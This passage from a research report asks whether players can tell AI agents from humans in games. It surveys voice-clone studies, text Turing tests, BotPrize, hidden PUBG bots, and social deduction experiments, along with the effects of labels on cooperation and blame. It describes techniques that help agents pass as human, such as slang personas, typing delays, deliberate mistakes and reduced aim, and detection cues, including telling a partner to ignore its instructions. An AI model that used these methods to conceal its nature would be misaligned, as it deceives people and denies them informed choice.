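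Listeners also often mistake a cloned voice for the person it copies. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Barrington and others, in which listeners judged that a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues tested whether AI voices can seem more human than real ones, as some AI-generated faces do. The clones sounded realistic, but not more human than the real voices.

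All of these clips test only the voice. In a conversation, the software would also have to decide what to say, choose when to speak and respond to other people.

### When the conversation is written

AI is much better at passing as human in text. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges messaged GPT-4.5 and a real person side by side for up to five minutes, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The experiment's 284 participants, who were psychology undergraduates and people recruited online, played 1,023 games. A typical game had only eight messages.

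The persona instruction behind that figure asked the model to be a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the same instruction, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%. Without it, LLaMa scored 38% and GPT-4.5 scored 36%, although both were still told to convince the judge that they were human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, partly because some judges did not expect an AI to be so rude. Bergen told UC San Diego that the successful models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge.

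Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges mistook GPT-5 for the human in 59% of 150 games and LLaMa in 56% of 151, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. The conversations had a median of 22 messages, and judges who exchanged more messages did no better. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but the model and the time limit both changed, so the result doesn't show whether the extra time helped judges.

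Judges mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked badly, probably because the models had learned from a lot of writing about both. The most accurate judges said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. In a game, where teammates often shout nonsense, players might do some of this testing by accident.

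The undergraduates did somewhat better than the online participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge of their campus, such as current slang and places to eat. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

AI agents can fail to pass as human even in text. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes short group chats in which people and AI agents wrote to one another and then judged who was human. People identified the agents fairly accurately, although some agents passed as human.

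### Why voice and text give different answers

The obvious explanation is that speech contains more evidence than text. Someone who types "lol idk" gives a judge almost no evidence, but saying it aloud reveals tone, hesitation, breath and perhaps a laugh. An AI has to reproduce all of these convincingly. In Jones and Bergen's test, the software also delayed the AI's messages according to their length and allowed only one message at a time, so timing revealed little.

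A persona instruction can change nearly everything a reader sees in text, including spelling, slang, message length and attitude. A system that speaks can follow the same instruction in its choice of words but still sound like an assistant, with a bright, even voice.

But the instructions probably account for part of the gap. GPT-4o appears in both sets of experiments. In the text experiments, where it had no persona, judges picked it over a person 21% of the time. In the speech experiments, where it had a brief role to play, listeners took it for human in 26% of English trials and 23% of Chinese ones. In an earlier text test by Jones and Bergen, judges chatted with one partner at a time and took GPT-4o with a full persona for human in 77% of cases. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but without a detailed character, GPT-4o did about as badly in writing as in speech. Li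 and colleagues gave their systems a line or two of role-play, so the low rates they found may underestimate what a determined operator could achieve by writing a better character.

The result also depends on how the question is asked. A judge who must choose which of two partners is human can pick the AI because the real human is dull or evasive. Li and colleagues' listeners judged each speaker alone, so a poor human performance did not help the AI.

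### A live partner with a face

In most of the voice studies above, the listeners took no part in the conversation. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people into live video calls with AI agents that had synthetic faces and voices. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, and instructed the agents to present themselves as human. The calls averaged about 13 minutes of speech.

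Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within 10 seconds that their partner was an AI. Another 13% said it took up to 30 seconds, and 3% said more than five minutes. Only 1% said they had never realised.

Those figures probably overstate how quickly people noticed. Barrington and colleagues asked people how long it had taken them to realise they were talking to an AI, which told them that it was one. Someone who had felt only vaguely uneasy could easily remember that as a realisation, and someone who had been fooled might not want to admit it. They did not record suspicion as it arose during the calls.

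The agent's face also did much to give it away. Unnatural movement was the most common clue, at 18% of those mentioned, followed by voice at 16% and facial expression at 11%. Participants rated the sound as the most realistic part of the agent overall. Without the picture, they would probably have taken longer to notice, and some might not have noticed at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that people seem to detect combinations of video, audio and text more easily than text or audio alone.

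The agents in the calls had other weaknesses that a voice-only agent could share. They spoke at about 150 words a minute, compared with about 100 for the people, because they hardly ever stumbled. They took almost four seconds on average to reply. Two agents suddenly changed language, and none could hang up, so some conversations ended in a long series of goodbyes.

### From the laboratory to a squad's voice chat

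None of these experiments took place in a game, so what follows is inference. A test with real players could prove parts of it wrong.

An AI voice should be hardest to detect in short calls. "Two on the roof" lasts about a second, which leaves little time for false enthusiasm or misplaced emotion to show. Calls are also supposed to be precise and factual, so speech that would sound mechanical in casual conversation sounds competent in a firefight. Li and colleagues found that the length of a recording made no clear difference to accuracy, but almost all of their recordings lasted at least 20 seconds, which is longer than many players ever speak at once during a match.

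Poor sound quality also helps an AI pass as human. Voice chat compresses speech, cheap microphones distort it, and explosions cover the breaths and small changes of pitch that listeners rely on. A real teammate may sound robotic for the same reasons, so a robotic voice is weaker evidence of an AI. But a synthetic voice with no background noise could stand out when everyone else has a fan or a sibling in the background, unless the operator adds noise. Noise also makes it harder for the AI to make out what players say. Hume measured roughly four times as many transcription errors in speech with background noise as in speech with background music.

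The judges in the listening studies knew they had to decide whether a voice was real, and in Müller and Choong's game they could replay it. A player is paying attention mostly to the match, hears a call once and reacts to it, and is unlikely to dwell on a delayed reply.

Players may not wonder whether a teammate is an AI. *Are you an AI?* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how often people raise the question unprompted, though in written crisis counselling rather than speech. Clients suspected they were dealing with an AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6% by March 2025. Repetitive, impersonal or slow replies were among the causes. The counsellors were human and often reassured clients of this. Players have less at stake than someone in a crisis, so they may wonder even less often. People on the video calls did report noticing without any warning, but they had a face to look at.

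A persona that suits the setting would also help. The one that worked so well in text was a young person fluent in internet slang, and few players would be surprised to meet someone like that in an online shooter squad.

Interruptions make an AI easier to spot. Squads talk over one another, change their minds mid-sentence and address several people at once. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice agents on recordings of people who hesitated and corrected themselves while asking for help with tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime interrupted least often, in 13.5% of cases. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 responded fastest but failed to take its turn 22% of the time. All the systems had trouble when speakers corrected themselves, as in "go left, no, wait, right". When two or three teammates speak at once, an agent also has to work out who is talking and whether anyone is talking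 to it, though a push-to-talk key would make this easier.

Laughing along with other players should also be difficult for an AI. When something absurd happens in a match, people laugh at slightly different moments, set each other off and try to talk through it. An AI could play a convincing laugh, much as Activision's patent application describes characters reacting to events, but it would have to follow both the joke and the people to join in for the right reason and stop when the others do. The systems in Li and colleagues' test were weak in emotion and timing, even though the researchers had already removed much of the overlapping speech.

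Long sessions give an agent more chances to reveal that it is not human. Its voice may drift, it may repeat the same phrase too often, or agreeableness that seemed pleasant in the first match may seem odd by the fifth. The evidence on time is mixed, though. Jones and Bergen's judges were still fooled after fifteen minutes, but friends who play together may talk for hours, which nobody in these experiments did.

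Shared memories are probably the hardest thing for an outsider's agent to fake. Players can ask a regular teammate about last night's match, a mutual friend or a joke from months ago, and a general persona contains none of this information. The campus students' modest advantage suggests that common ground helps, though it did not protect most of them. Players who meet a stranger in a single match have no shared history to check. An agent that keeps records of past games, as PUBG Ally does, can also build up shared memories with anyone who plays with it for long enough.

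## Can players tell an AI from how it plays and behaves in a group?

An agent that keeps its microphone off can still reveal that it is an AI by how it moves, aims and makes decisions. Programmers have competed to hide these signs since 2008, the first year of BotPrize, a contest to build a bot that could pass for a human in a shooter.

### BotPrize

The contest took place in *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a fast game in which players hunt one another through 3D arenas. People and bots fought in the same matches. Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* explains that the players labelled each character they met as bot or human while trying to kill it. MIT Technology Review reported that the organisers of one of the earlier contests turned off chat so that only physical behaviour counted, and changed how the weapons worked to draw out more spontaneous play.

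In 2012, two bots became the first to be judged human more than half the time. Judges took MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, for human 52.2% of the time, and UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, about 52% of the time. They took the average real person for human only about 40% of the time, according to Kotaku's *This Video Game Enemy is More Human Than Humans*. The judges were players who knew that bots were present and had to label everyone quickly, and they evidently had a poor idea of how humans play.

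UT Austin Computer Science reported that the UT^2 team had run its own study of how judges make their decisions. The team developed the bot's fighting by artificial evolution, which keeps the versions that perform best. In TechSpot's *Custom UT2004 bots are more human than real-life players*, the team explained that a bot rewarded only for kills evolves towards perfect aim, which looks inhuman. The team therefore reduced the bot's accuracy at long range and during rapid movement, and let it evolve within those limits. The bot also used recordings of human players to free itself when it got stuck.

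MirrorBot copied the behaviour of the players it met, and Polceanu's paper *MirrorBot* argues that this made it seem more human. That makes sense if judges tested characters by doing something odd, such as jumping on the spot, and watching for a response.

### A replacement in mid-match

BotPrize judges knew they were looking for bots. In *Bot or not?*, Pfau, Smeddinck and colleagues (2020) hid their experiment inside an ordinary online game to learn whether software could take over from a player whose connection fails. They released *Korona:Nemesis*, a free fighting game for four players, and collected complete data from 312 people over four weeks. Players attack with seven elements, each strong against some and weak against others.

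*Deep Player Behavior Modeling*, a dissertation by Pfau (2021), describes the full procedure. During each 20-round match, a small neural network learned which action each player tended to choose in a given situation. At a random point between rounds 5 and 15, the game replaced one player with the network trained on that player, keeping the same name, appearance and score. The replaced player continued in a copy of the match against three bots. Afterwards, players said which of the others they thought were bots.

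| Who controlled the character | Judged human (%) | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 87 | 78 |
| A network trained on the replaced player | 85 | 62 |
| A simple bot that chose elements at random | 33 | 229 |

Pfau and colleagues conclude that players could not tell the trained networks from people. The two rates are close, but with so few judgments, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points. The networks could therefore have done noticeably worse than people without the study detecting it.

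The design also favoured the networks. A person had controlled each replaced character for between a quarter and three quarters of the match, so anyone who answered "human" was partly right. The simple bots usually filled empty places from the start. Some of the difference between 85% and 33% may therefore reflect the time a person spent in control.

Only 24 players completed a longer questionnaire about sudden changes in the others' behaviour. Those who had spotted a replacement were more likely to say that somebody had started to behave differently, but no more likely to say that anyone had become better, worse or more predictable. This fits with the networks playing about as well as the people they replaced, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

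Three players reported playing alongside a friend and talking to them throughout. They noticed the replacement mainly because their accounts of the match stopped agreeing once one of them was in the copy. They might have missed it from the play alone.

### Agents in a group conversation

An agent in a group has to convince several people that it is human, and they can compare what they noticed. Flamino, Modi and colleagues ran 17 text games with places for three students and three AI agents in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024). They told the students about the agents only at the end. For an hour, players paired off for private chats about which diet best balanced nutrition and concern for the climate. Players earned points for changing someone's mind and for ending up in the majority. The agents used GPT-4 and Llama 2, language models that are now old.

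Flamino and colleagues searched the students' messages for words such as "bot" and "ChatGPT" and found that 14 students (27%), across nine of the games, had identified an agent. The search would have missed anyone who noticed an agent but kept quiet or used other words.

Students voiced suspicion in 21 conversations with agents. In 13 of these, the agent caused it by, for example, writing at length in formal language, repeating a phrase, saying hello mid-conversation or replying to its own message. In the other eight, the student was already looking for bots.

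Suspicion did not spread reliably among the students. It passed from one to another in six conversations, but 13 students in the nine affected games never identified an agent. An agent that one student had caught could still pass as human with the next. In a game with no agents, someone accused a real person of being one. Private chats probably slowed the spread of suspicion, whereas everyone in a squad's voice chat would hear an accusation at once.

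When students also named the most and least convincing players, agents received 18 of the 42 nominations for most convincing and 31 of the 42 for least convincing. Students changed their opinion after 3% of their conversations with agents and 16% of those with other students in the same games. An agent could evidently avoid accusation and still have less influence than a person.

### Newer agents in games of hidden roles

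More recent experiments use social deduction games, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them. In *Mafia*, for example, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the group votes out suspects. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) added one AI agent to each of 21 games of *Mafia*, which a total of 64 people played by group text chat. The agent decided whether to speak before deciding what to say, and it delayed each message as if it were typing. The people knew that one player in each game was an AI.

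The agent's timing closely matched that of the human players, and it sent about as many messages as they did, but its messages averaged 11 words, compared with four for theirs. When players were asked after each game to identify the agent, 59.6% of their answers were correct. This is much better than chance, since a typical game had about eight players and a random guess among the other seven would have been right only about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless take the result to mean that players struggled to detect the agent.

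Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, did not tell their 44 participants that AI agents were playing. In each game of *Avalon*, three agents and one person tried to identify two human saboteurs. The researchers' own agent combined a language model with a separate calculation of who was probably lying, and teams with this agent won 67% of their games. Participants rated its comments as more helpful than those of human players, unlike the unpersuasive agents of 2024. The researchers did not ask participants to identify the human players, but they mention that people easily detected the agents because the agents repeated themselves.

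*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that went further by having agents imitate particular people. Middle-school pupils at a summer camp played in groups of three, and each child had an AI double that used their name and hobbies and copied their writing style. Everyone chatted under code names for 100 seconds, then the children voted on who was an AI, and the cycle repeated.

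On the first day, 79.3% of votes went to an AI. On the second, the share rose to 86.7%, even though the doubles had more personal information and resembled the children more closely. The increase could be due to chance. High scores were also easier to get than they might seem, because three of the five other players were AI at the start, so a random vote had a 60% chance of being right. Each child could also easily recognise the AI claiming to be them.

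The change in the children's methods is more informative. Messages that relied on something the AI could not know rose from 3% to 15% of all messages. One child asked what colour the wall was, and another asked for a full surname. Messages coordinating votes roughly doubled, while random chatter fell sharply. Strangers in an online squad are not in the same room, but they could ask about something visible in the game, such as the graffiti that Ubisoft's Jaspar could not read.

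Agents have improved since 2024 at choosing when to speak, helping a team and imitating an individual. People who knew an agent was present still identified it more often than they would have by guessing. But Eckhaus and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and Schumacher and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. Both are small models, much less capable than the best models of 2026, so current agents may be harder to identify.

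Success in these games also doesn't show that an agent passes for human. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), 16 people each played *Werewolf*, a close relative of *Mafia*, with four AI agents, and the researchers' agent received the fewest votes on average. Players voted for whoever they thought was a werewolf, so the votes didn't measure whether a player seemed human. Games played only among AI agents, as in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), have no human judges.

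### The cues, and how far to trust them

The bots in *Battlefield 6*, a large-scale military shooter, show what players notice when a developer has not hidden the signs of a bot. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6's bots tea-bag when they're scared, sacrifice themselves* describes a reporter's experience playing before the game's release, when bots filled empty player slots. The bots aimed badly and ignored cover. Some walked past without firing while the reporter stood still, texting.

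**Aim** is the most obvious cue and one of the easiest to fake. Poor aim may come from a simple bot or a beginner, and perfect aim may come from a bot or a person using cheating software. The UT^2 team showed years ago that a programmer can set a bot's accuracy anywhere in between.

**Movement** takes more work to imitate. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that had learned to cross a game map quickly. The agents swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. The researchers retrained an agent with a small penalty for each fault and gave it finer control over turning. People who watched pairs of videos could then no longer reliably tell its movement from a person's. However, the trips took a skilled agent only about 12 seconds, and no one attacked it along the way. The researchers also asked viewers which video looked more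 like how people navigate in reality, not which one a person had made.

**Timing** can reveal an agent in both play and conversation. An agent can react faster than any person, or at suspiciously regular intervals, but a programmer can add delays and vary them. Eckhaus and colleagues' agent did this well enough that players rated its timing higher than its general likeness to a human, once they knew which player it was.

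**Reactions to the unexpected** are harder to prepare. A person who finds an enemy standing idle will probably shoot, laugh or suspect a trap. The *Battlefield 6* bots did none of these, presumably because their rules didn't cover the case. BotPrize's altered weapons and the question about the wall also relied on surprise. Language models handle surprises in conversation much better than old bots did, but the software that moves and shoots may still follow fixed rules, as it does in Krafton's and Ubisoft's designs.

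**Help given to teammates** can be an unreliable sign of whether a player is human. Enemy bots in *Battlefield 6* ran into the open to revive one another, even under fire from a tank, which few people would do every time. But friendly bots often ignored the reporter's requests for ammunition or stood on top of the reporter's fallen character without reviving it, which the reporter found quite like real players. Selfishness and inattention are poor evidence that a teammate is a machine, but tireless help might be better.

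**Consistency across matches** may not show that a regular teammate is human, because software can also pick up a person's habits and keep them from one day to the next. In a study in Pfau's dissertation, players of the online role-playing game *Aion* could fight an opponent once a day for four weeks, and software retrained it daily on their own play. The players did not know this beforehand, but some recognised themselves. One wrote that the opponent first used the same skills at random and "later he added my combos". An agent that played identically every time would still stand out, since people have bad days.

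### Voice and play together

No published study appears to have measured how often players mistake an agent for a human when it both speaks aloud and plays beside them. *Korona:Nemesis* tested only play, and the listening studies tested only voices. Cicero comes closest, but it played a slow board game by text, which demands much less coordination than a firefight.

Passing the voice and play tests separately would not show that one agent could pass both at once, partly because two weak clues together make a stronger one. If the clues are independent and a player weighs them well, the sensitivities described earlier combine as d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²). For example, if d′ is 0.6 for an agent's voice and 0.8 for its play, it is 1.0 for both together. With equal numbers of people and agents and no bias toward either answer, a judge would be right 62% of the time from the voice, 66% from the play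 and 69% from both. A small study could easily miss the effect of voice or play alone but detect their combined effect.

A mismatch between voice and play could give an agent away even if each were perfect. For example, if one person controlled a character while its voice came from recordings of another, the play and the voice would each pass a separate test because both are human. The combination would fail as soon as a recording warning of a sniper on the roof played while the character stared at the floor. Neither a listening test nor a silent match checks for such a mismatch.

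Combining voice with play could also help an agent pass as human. Players who hear a friendly, believable voice may stop examining how the agent moves, or attribute a strange decision to inexperience. Separate tests of voice and play cannot show whether the combination would make an agent easier or harder to detect overall.

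## What happens to trust when players do not know who is human?

After *PUBG: Battlegrounds* added computer-controlled opponents that players could not tell from people, those who met them played more and spent more time with their friends. In the game, dozens of players fight on one map until a single player or team remains. In *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (2026), Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu used the game's records to measure how the bots affected players' habits.

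*PUBG* added bots to some matches in 2020 because beginners kept losing to veterans and leaving. The developers said openly that they wanted to "improve the gaming experience for low-skilled players", according to Yang's *Fake it until they make it* (George Mason University, 2026). They also made the bots weak. In the study covered by the *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"*, 92.5% of players could eliminate opponents from farther away than the average bot could.

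According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), players knew that some matches contained bots and could choose human-only modes. They usually could not tell which opponents were bots during a match, but they could find out afterwards from the match records.

### Players who met bots and players who did not

Yang and colleagues followed 3,798 players of the PC version from 2 December 2019 to 3 August 2020. Some of them began playing matches with bots and from then on played only those matches. The rest played only against humans. The researchers measured how much the habits of each player who switched to bot matches changed, then subtracted the change among the other players over the same weeks. If players who switched went from two games a week to three while the others went from two to two and a half, this method would attribute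 an increase of half a game a week to the bots.

| Weekly outcome | Headline increase | Increase in a model without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 16.7% | 0.25 games |
| Time played | 49.3% | 2.5 minutes |
| Games with friends | 8.8% | 0.13 games |
| Time with friends | 27.7% | 1.5 minutes |

The increases in minutes are small because most people in the sample played very little. Before meeting any bots, the exposed players averaged about three minutes a week, which means they did not play in most weeks.

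So many empty weeks also make the percentages unreliable. The main model uses logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, such models usually add one to every total first. This shrinks the percentage increase when totals are small. For example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.55 games a week is 83%, but only 19% after adding one to both figures. When the researchers switched to a method that handles zeros directly, the estimated increase in games was 78% instead of 16.7%.

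The study period includes the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people were stuck at home. Any general rise in gaming should cancel out, because the main model compares the two groups within the same weeks. When the researchers used the number of confirmed US cases in place of that week-by-week comparison, the estimates fell by roughly half. The effect had the same direction in every check in the appendices, but its size changed.

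A harder problem is that playing more makes a player more likely to meet bots. Someone who stopped playing soon after the change had little chance to meet any, so the unexposed group may contain more people who were already losing interest. The researchers checked for this and found that the two groups' habits had changed in parallel during the weeks before exposure, and that nothing about a player's earlier play consistently predicted whether or when they would meet bots. But they also calculated that a hidden difference could be enough to explain the extra playing time if it raised one player's odds of meeting bots by about 80% over those of a similar player.

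The timing of the effect is another reason for caution. In the week when players first met bots, the share of their games played with friends jumped by 33 percentage points. From the following week, it was only 8 to 11 points above the comparison group. Part of the jump is probably automatic, because a player has to play that week to meet a bot, while many of the unexposed players did not play that week. The smaller rise lasted for at least eight weeks and is better evidence of a real change.

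### Wins that feel earned

Yang and colleagues explain the effect through self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to succeed. Beginners who eliminate a few opponents, and cannot tell that they were bots, think they are improving. This makes them keener to play and more willing to join friends, because they expect to contribute. One interviewee described the fear that holds such players back: "I'm worried my inexperience might drag the team down."

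The researchers also proposed a competing hypothesis, that players who know some opponents are weak bots might attribute every success to the bots and gain no confidence. The extra play suggests that, on average, this did not happen.

The direct evidence for the confidence explanation is weaker. The researchers had no measure of players' beliefs, so they inferred them from behaviour. They treated longer-range shots as a sign of confidence, and more assists (damage that helps a teammate finish off an opponent) as a sign of responsibility towards the team. Both rose after players met bots, but they could have risen without players feeling more capable, because weak bots are easier to hit from a distance and a squad that meets more easy targets will collect more assists.

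Faster matchmaking does not explain why people played more matches, since the records show no change in waiting times. Matches with bots were shorter, which would let people fit in more of them, but that would not explain why total playing time also rose.

The researchers also interviewed ten players, each of whom had played at least ten matches with bots and ten without. Several had expected the bots to be stupid and were pleasantly surprised. One said the whole match felt smoother and more fun, and another said it hardly felt different from playing against people. All ten said they would be more eager to keep playing and to team up with friends after a run of matches with eliminations than after a run without.

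These answers only partly support the confidence explanation, because they show that players like winning, but not that they have to believe they beat a person. Some interviewees chose matches with bots because they knew about the bots. One went to them after losing streaks to "score easy kills and build some momentum", and another felt more relaxed knowing the opposition would be weaker. People who avoided the bots because they disliked them would not have played the ten matches needed to qualify for an interview.

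### Help for beginners, or a false belief?

On a charitable reading, the hidden bots served as good training partners. The effects were stronger for novices, and even stronger for people who had preferred random teammates but began to play with friends. Skilled players did not lose out either, which Yang attributes to beginners staying long enough to become worthwhile opponents. Nobody made friends with a bot, because the bots only played as opponents.

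Yang remarks that obviously artificial opponents would make an achievement "feel less valuable". If so, a less charitable reading is that part of the benefit comes from players' mistaken belief that they beat a person, which a label would correct. The publisher knows the opponent was artificial and gains from the extra hours of play.

The charitable reading, that playing with bots builds lasting confidence, doesn't fit well with the results for players who went back to human-only matches. Their estimated increase in games with friends was about a quarter as large as that of players who stayed with the bots, and their estimated increase in time with friends was about an eighth as large. If the confidence had lasted, the two groups should have been closer, although the players who left may have been less sociable to begin with.

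Critics of hidden bots object more to the concealment than to the bots. In *Games that try to sneak bots into multiplayer matches are automatically trash*, PC Gamer's Morgan Park calls bots a useful feature that developers have turned into "a tool of deception". Park objects that studios let players believe they are doing well to get more hours of play out of them. Game Informer's *How Bots Could Ruin Games Forever* (2020) grants that bots shorten queues and give players fun, easy targets, but warns against combining them with the data publishers collect and the ways publishers make money. Both are opinion pieces, and neither shows how many players share the objection.

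Publishers defend the bots as a service to beginners, as *PUBG*'s developers did. Krafton has also said that users dislike bots that are too good, which gives it a reason to keep them weak besides flattering players. It also openly labels some of the AI it puts in the game. The teammate in its 2026 test was labelled as AI and named Ella, according to Niko Partners' *Krafton starts testing AI teammate system in PUBG*.

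The *PUBG* study cannot settle this argument because it compares matches with hidden bots to matches without bots. No group played against equally weak bots that were labeled as bots. The results therefore support giving beginners weaker opponents, but they don't show whether the game needs to hide that those opponents are bots. The interviews suggest that players would still get at least some of the benefit if bots were labeled, since players who knew which matches had bots sought those matches out.

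The results also can't be assumed to hold for agents that talk, because the *PUBG* bots were silent opponents. A friendly talking agent in the squad could replace a human friend instead of leading the player to find one, and the study did not test this.

### The effect of a label on cooperation

To separate the effects of a partner's behaviour from those of people's beliefs about the partner, an experiment has to vary the two independently. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues did this with 698 people recruited online. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, but either can do better in a single round by betraying a partner who cooperates.

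About half the participants played with a person and half with a bot that learned as it played. In each group, some participants were told the truth about their partner. The others were given a false label, so they took a bot for a person or a person for a bot.

The bots rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long betrayals, and participants cooperated with them 46% of the time, against 41% with humans. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. This gap was not clearly present in the first round, but it appeared by the second and lasted through the 50th and last.

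A bot passing as human got more cooperation than an actual human did, but lost that advantage when participants knew what it was. Participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so even someone with good intentions has a practical reason to conceal such an agent. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to get the benefit without deceiving anyone by telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as if it were human. This advice made little difference to how they behaved.

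The researchers point out that an agent can't ask a particular person for consent to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it isn't. People could only agree in advance to a general policy. *PUBG*'s arrangement comes fairly close to that, since players know that some matches have bots and can avoid those matches. An outsider who puts an agent into ordinary matches on a private account gives the other players no such choice.

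Later work with language models found a similar effect. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people again played the prisoner's dilemma with AI agents, which were labeled as a human, a language model or a rule-based program. People cooperated more when the label was "human" than when it was either kind of AI. They also took longer to decide when the label was "human", which may mean that they gave those decisions more thought.

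But an AI label does not always matter. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play in groups of three humans and one bot, which they labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each token a player contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to that player but left the group as a whole half a token better off. Selfish players would therefore contribute nothing, while a group whose members trusted one another would contribute everything.

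The label made no detectable difference to what people gave. Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than five tokens in either direction, though they had not specified that limit in the plan they registered before the study. Giving depended most on how much the group had given in the previous round and on the player's own earlier habits.

The researchers attribute the contrast with two-player games to the fact that participants saw only the group's total. They didn't know what the supposed AI had contributed, so they couldn't hold it against the AI. A shooter squad is closer to the two-player case. Teammates see who revived whom and who ran away, and they hear who is talking, so they could connect an AI label to a particular player's behavior.

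In most online matches, players know that some of the others may be artificial, but not which ones. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on mixed groups, describes an experiment under roughly those conditions. When people knew that artificial agents were present but not which participants they were, the agents' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation across the whole network did not rise significantly. The review also reports that a few bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation in a group when nobody knows about them, while groups with identifiable bots do no better than all-human groups.

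Undisclosed AI teammates can also make a group worse. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people joined ten-minute text chats in groups of three. Some groups included one or two AI agents, but nobody told the participants this was possible. The groups ranked survival gear, debated an ethical dilemma or wrote a story. Some agents were told to be encouraging and others to challenge what people said.

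Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AI. The challenging agents lowered the quality of the discussion and psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished. The encouraging agents improved the discussion but did not change psychological safety. Yan and colleagues found that both effects held after accounting for how well each person could detect the agents.

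A player who feels stupid after a match because a teammate questioned every decision may therefore have been reacting to a setting that an operator chose. The player would probably blame the teammate's personality, or people in general. The experiment used text and paid volunteers, but criticism heard through a headset seems likely to hurt at least as much.

### Who takes the blame

Squads often argue about whose fault a defeat was, and an AI teammate changes who gets the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people across four studies to imagine a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as turning down qualified applicants from a protected group. The team paired a human employee with either another human or an AI, and the description did not indicate which member was at fault.

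People held the human employee more responsible, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, when the other team member was an AI. This held even when participants imagined that they were the employee, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits set by others, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently.

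If this carries over to games, a player who loses alongside a labelled AI would get more of the blame, from others and from themselves, than one who loses alongside a stranger. An unlabelled agent would take a share of the blame as a person would. Calling a human teammate a bot could also shift blame onto the squad members still thought to be human. But the finding may not carry over, because lending decisions have a moral weight that a lost match does not, and players can blame a bot for playing badly.

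### How often an accusation would be right

Players who know that some voices are artificial may start to guess which. The speech-to-speech Turing test gives a rough idea of how accurate their guesses would be, with measured error rates in place of the invented ones in the earlier example of 100 players. Li and colleagues report that, overall, judges recognised 83.6% of the machine dialogues and 70.3% of the human ones, so they mistook the human speaker for a machine in 29.7% of the human dialogues.

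Suppose 1,000 voices include 50 AI agents, or 5%. A listener with those error rates would correctly call 42 of the agents AI. The same listener would also call 282 of the 950 people AI. That makes 324 accusations, of which only 42, or 13%, are right. In general, if p is the share of voices that are AI, the share of accusations that are right is

0.836p / (0.836p + 0.297(1 − p)).

| Share of voices that are AI | Accusations that are right | Voices accepted as human that are really AI |
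|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 1% |
| 26% | 50% | 8% |
| 50% | 74% | 19% |

The listener is equally good at the task in every row, and only the number of agents changes. Most accusations will be false until about a quarter of all voices are artificial. When agents are rare, a listener who accepts somebody as human will nearly always be right.

The 5% is an assumption, and the error rates could be higher or lower. In English, Li and colleagues' listeners wrongly suspected only 13% of real speakers, and at that rate about a quarter of accusations would be right. Listeners in Müller and Choong's experiment with short clips were more suspicious and less accurate, so only about 9% of their accusations would be right. None of these listeners were playing a match at the same time.

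When two squadmates agree that a voice is AI, they are still more likely to be wrong than right. If both had the overall error rates and judged independently, the chance that they were right would rise from 13% to 29%. With three it would reach 54%. But squadmates' judgments are not independent. They hear the same voice through the same bad microphone, so whatever misled the first will often mislead the others, especially once somebody has said aloud that the voice is AI.

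### What suspicion costs people

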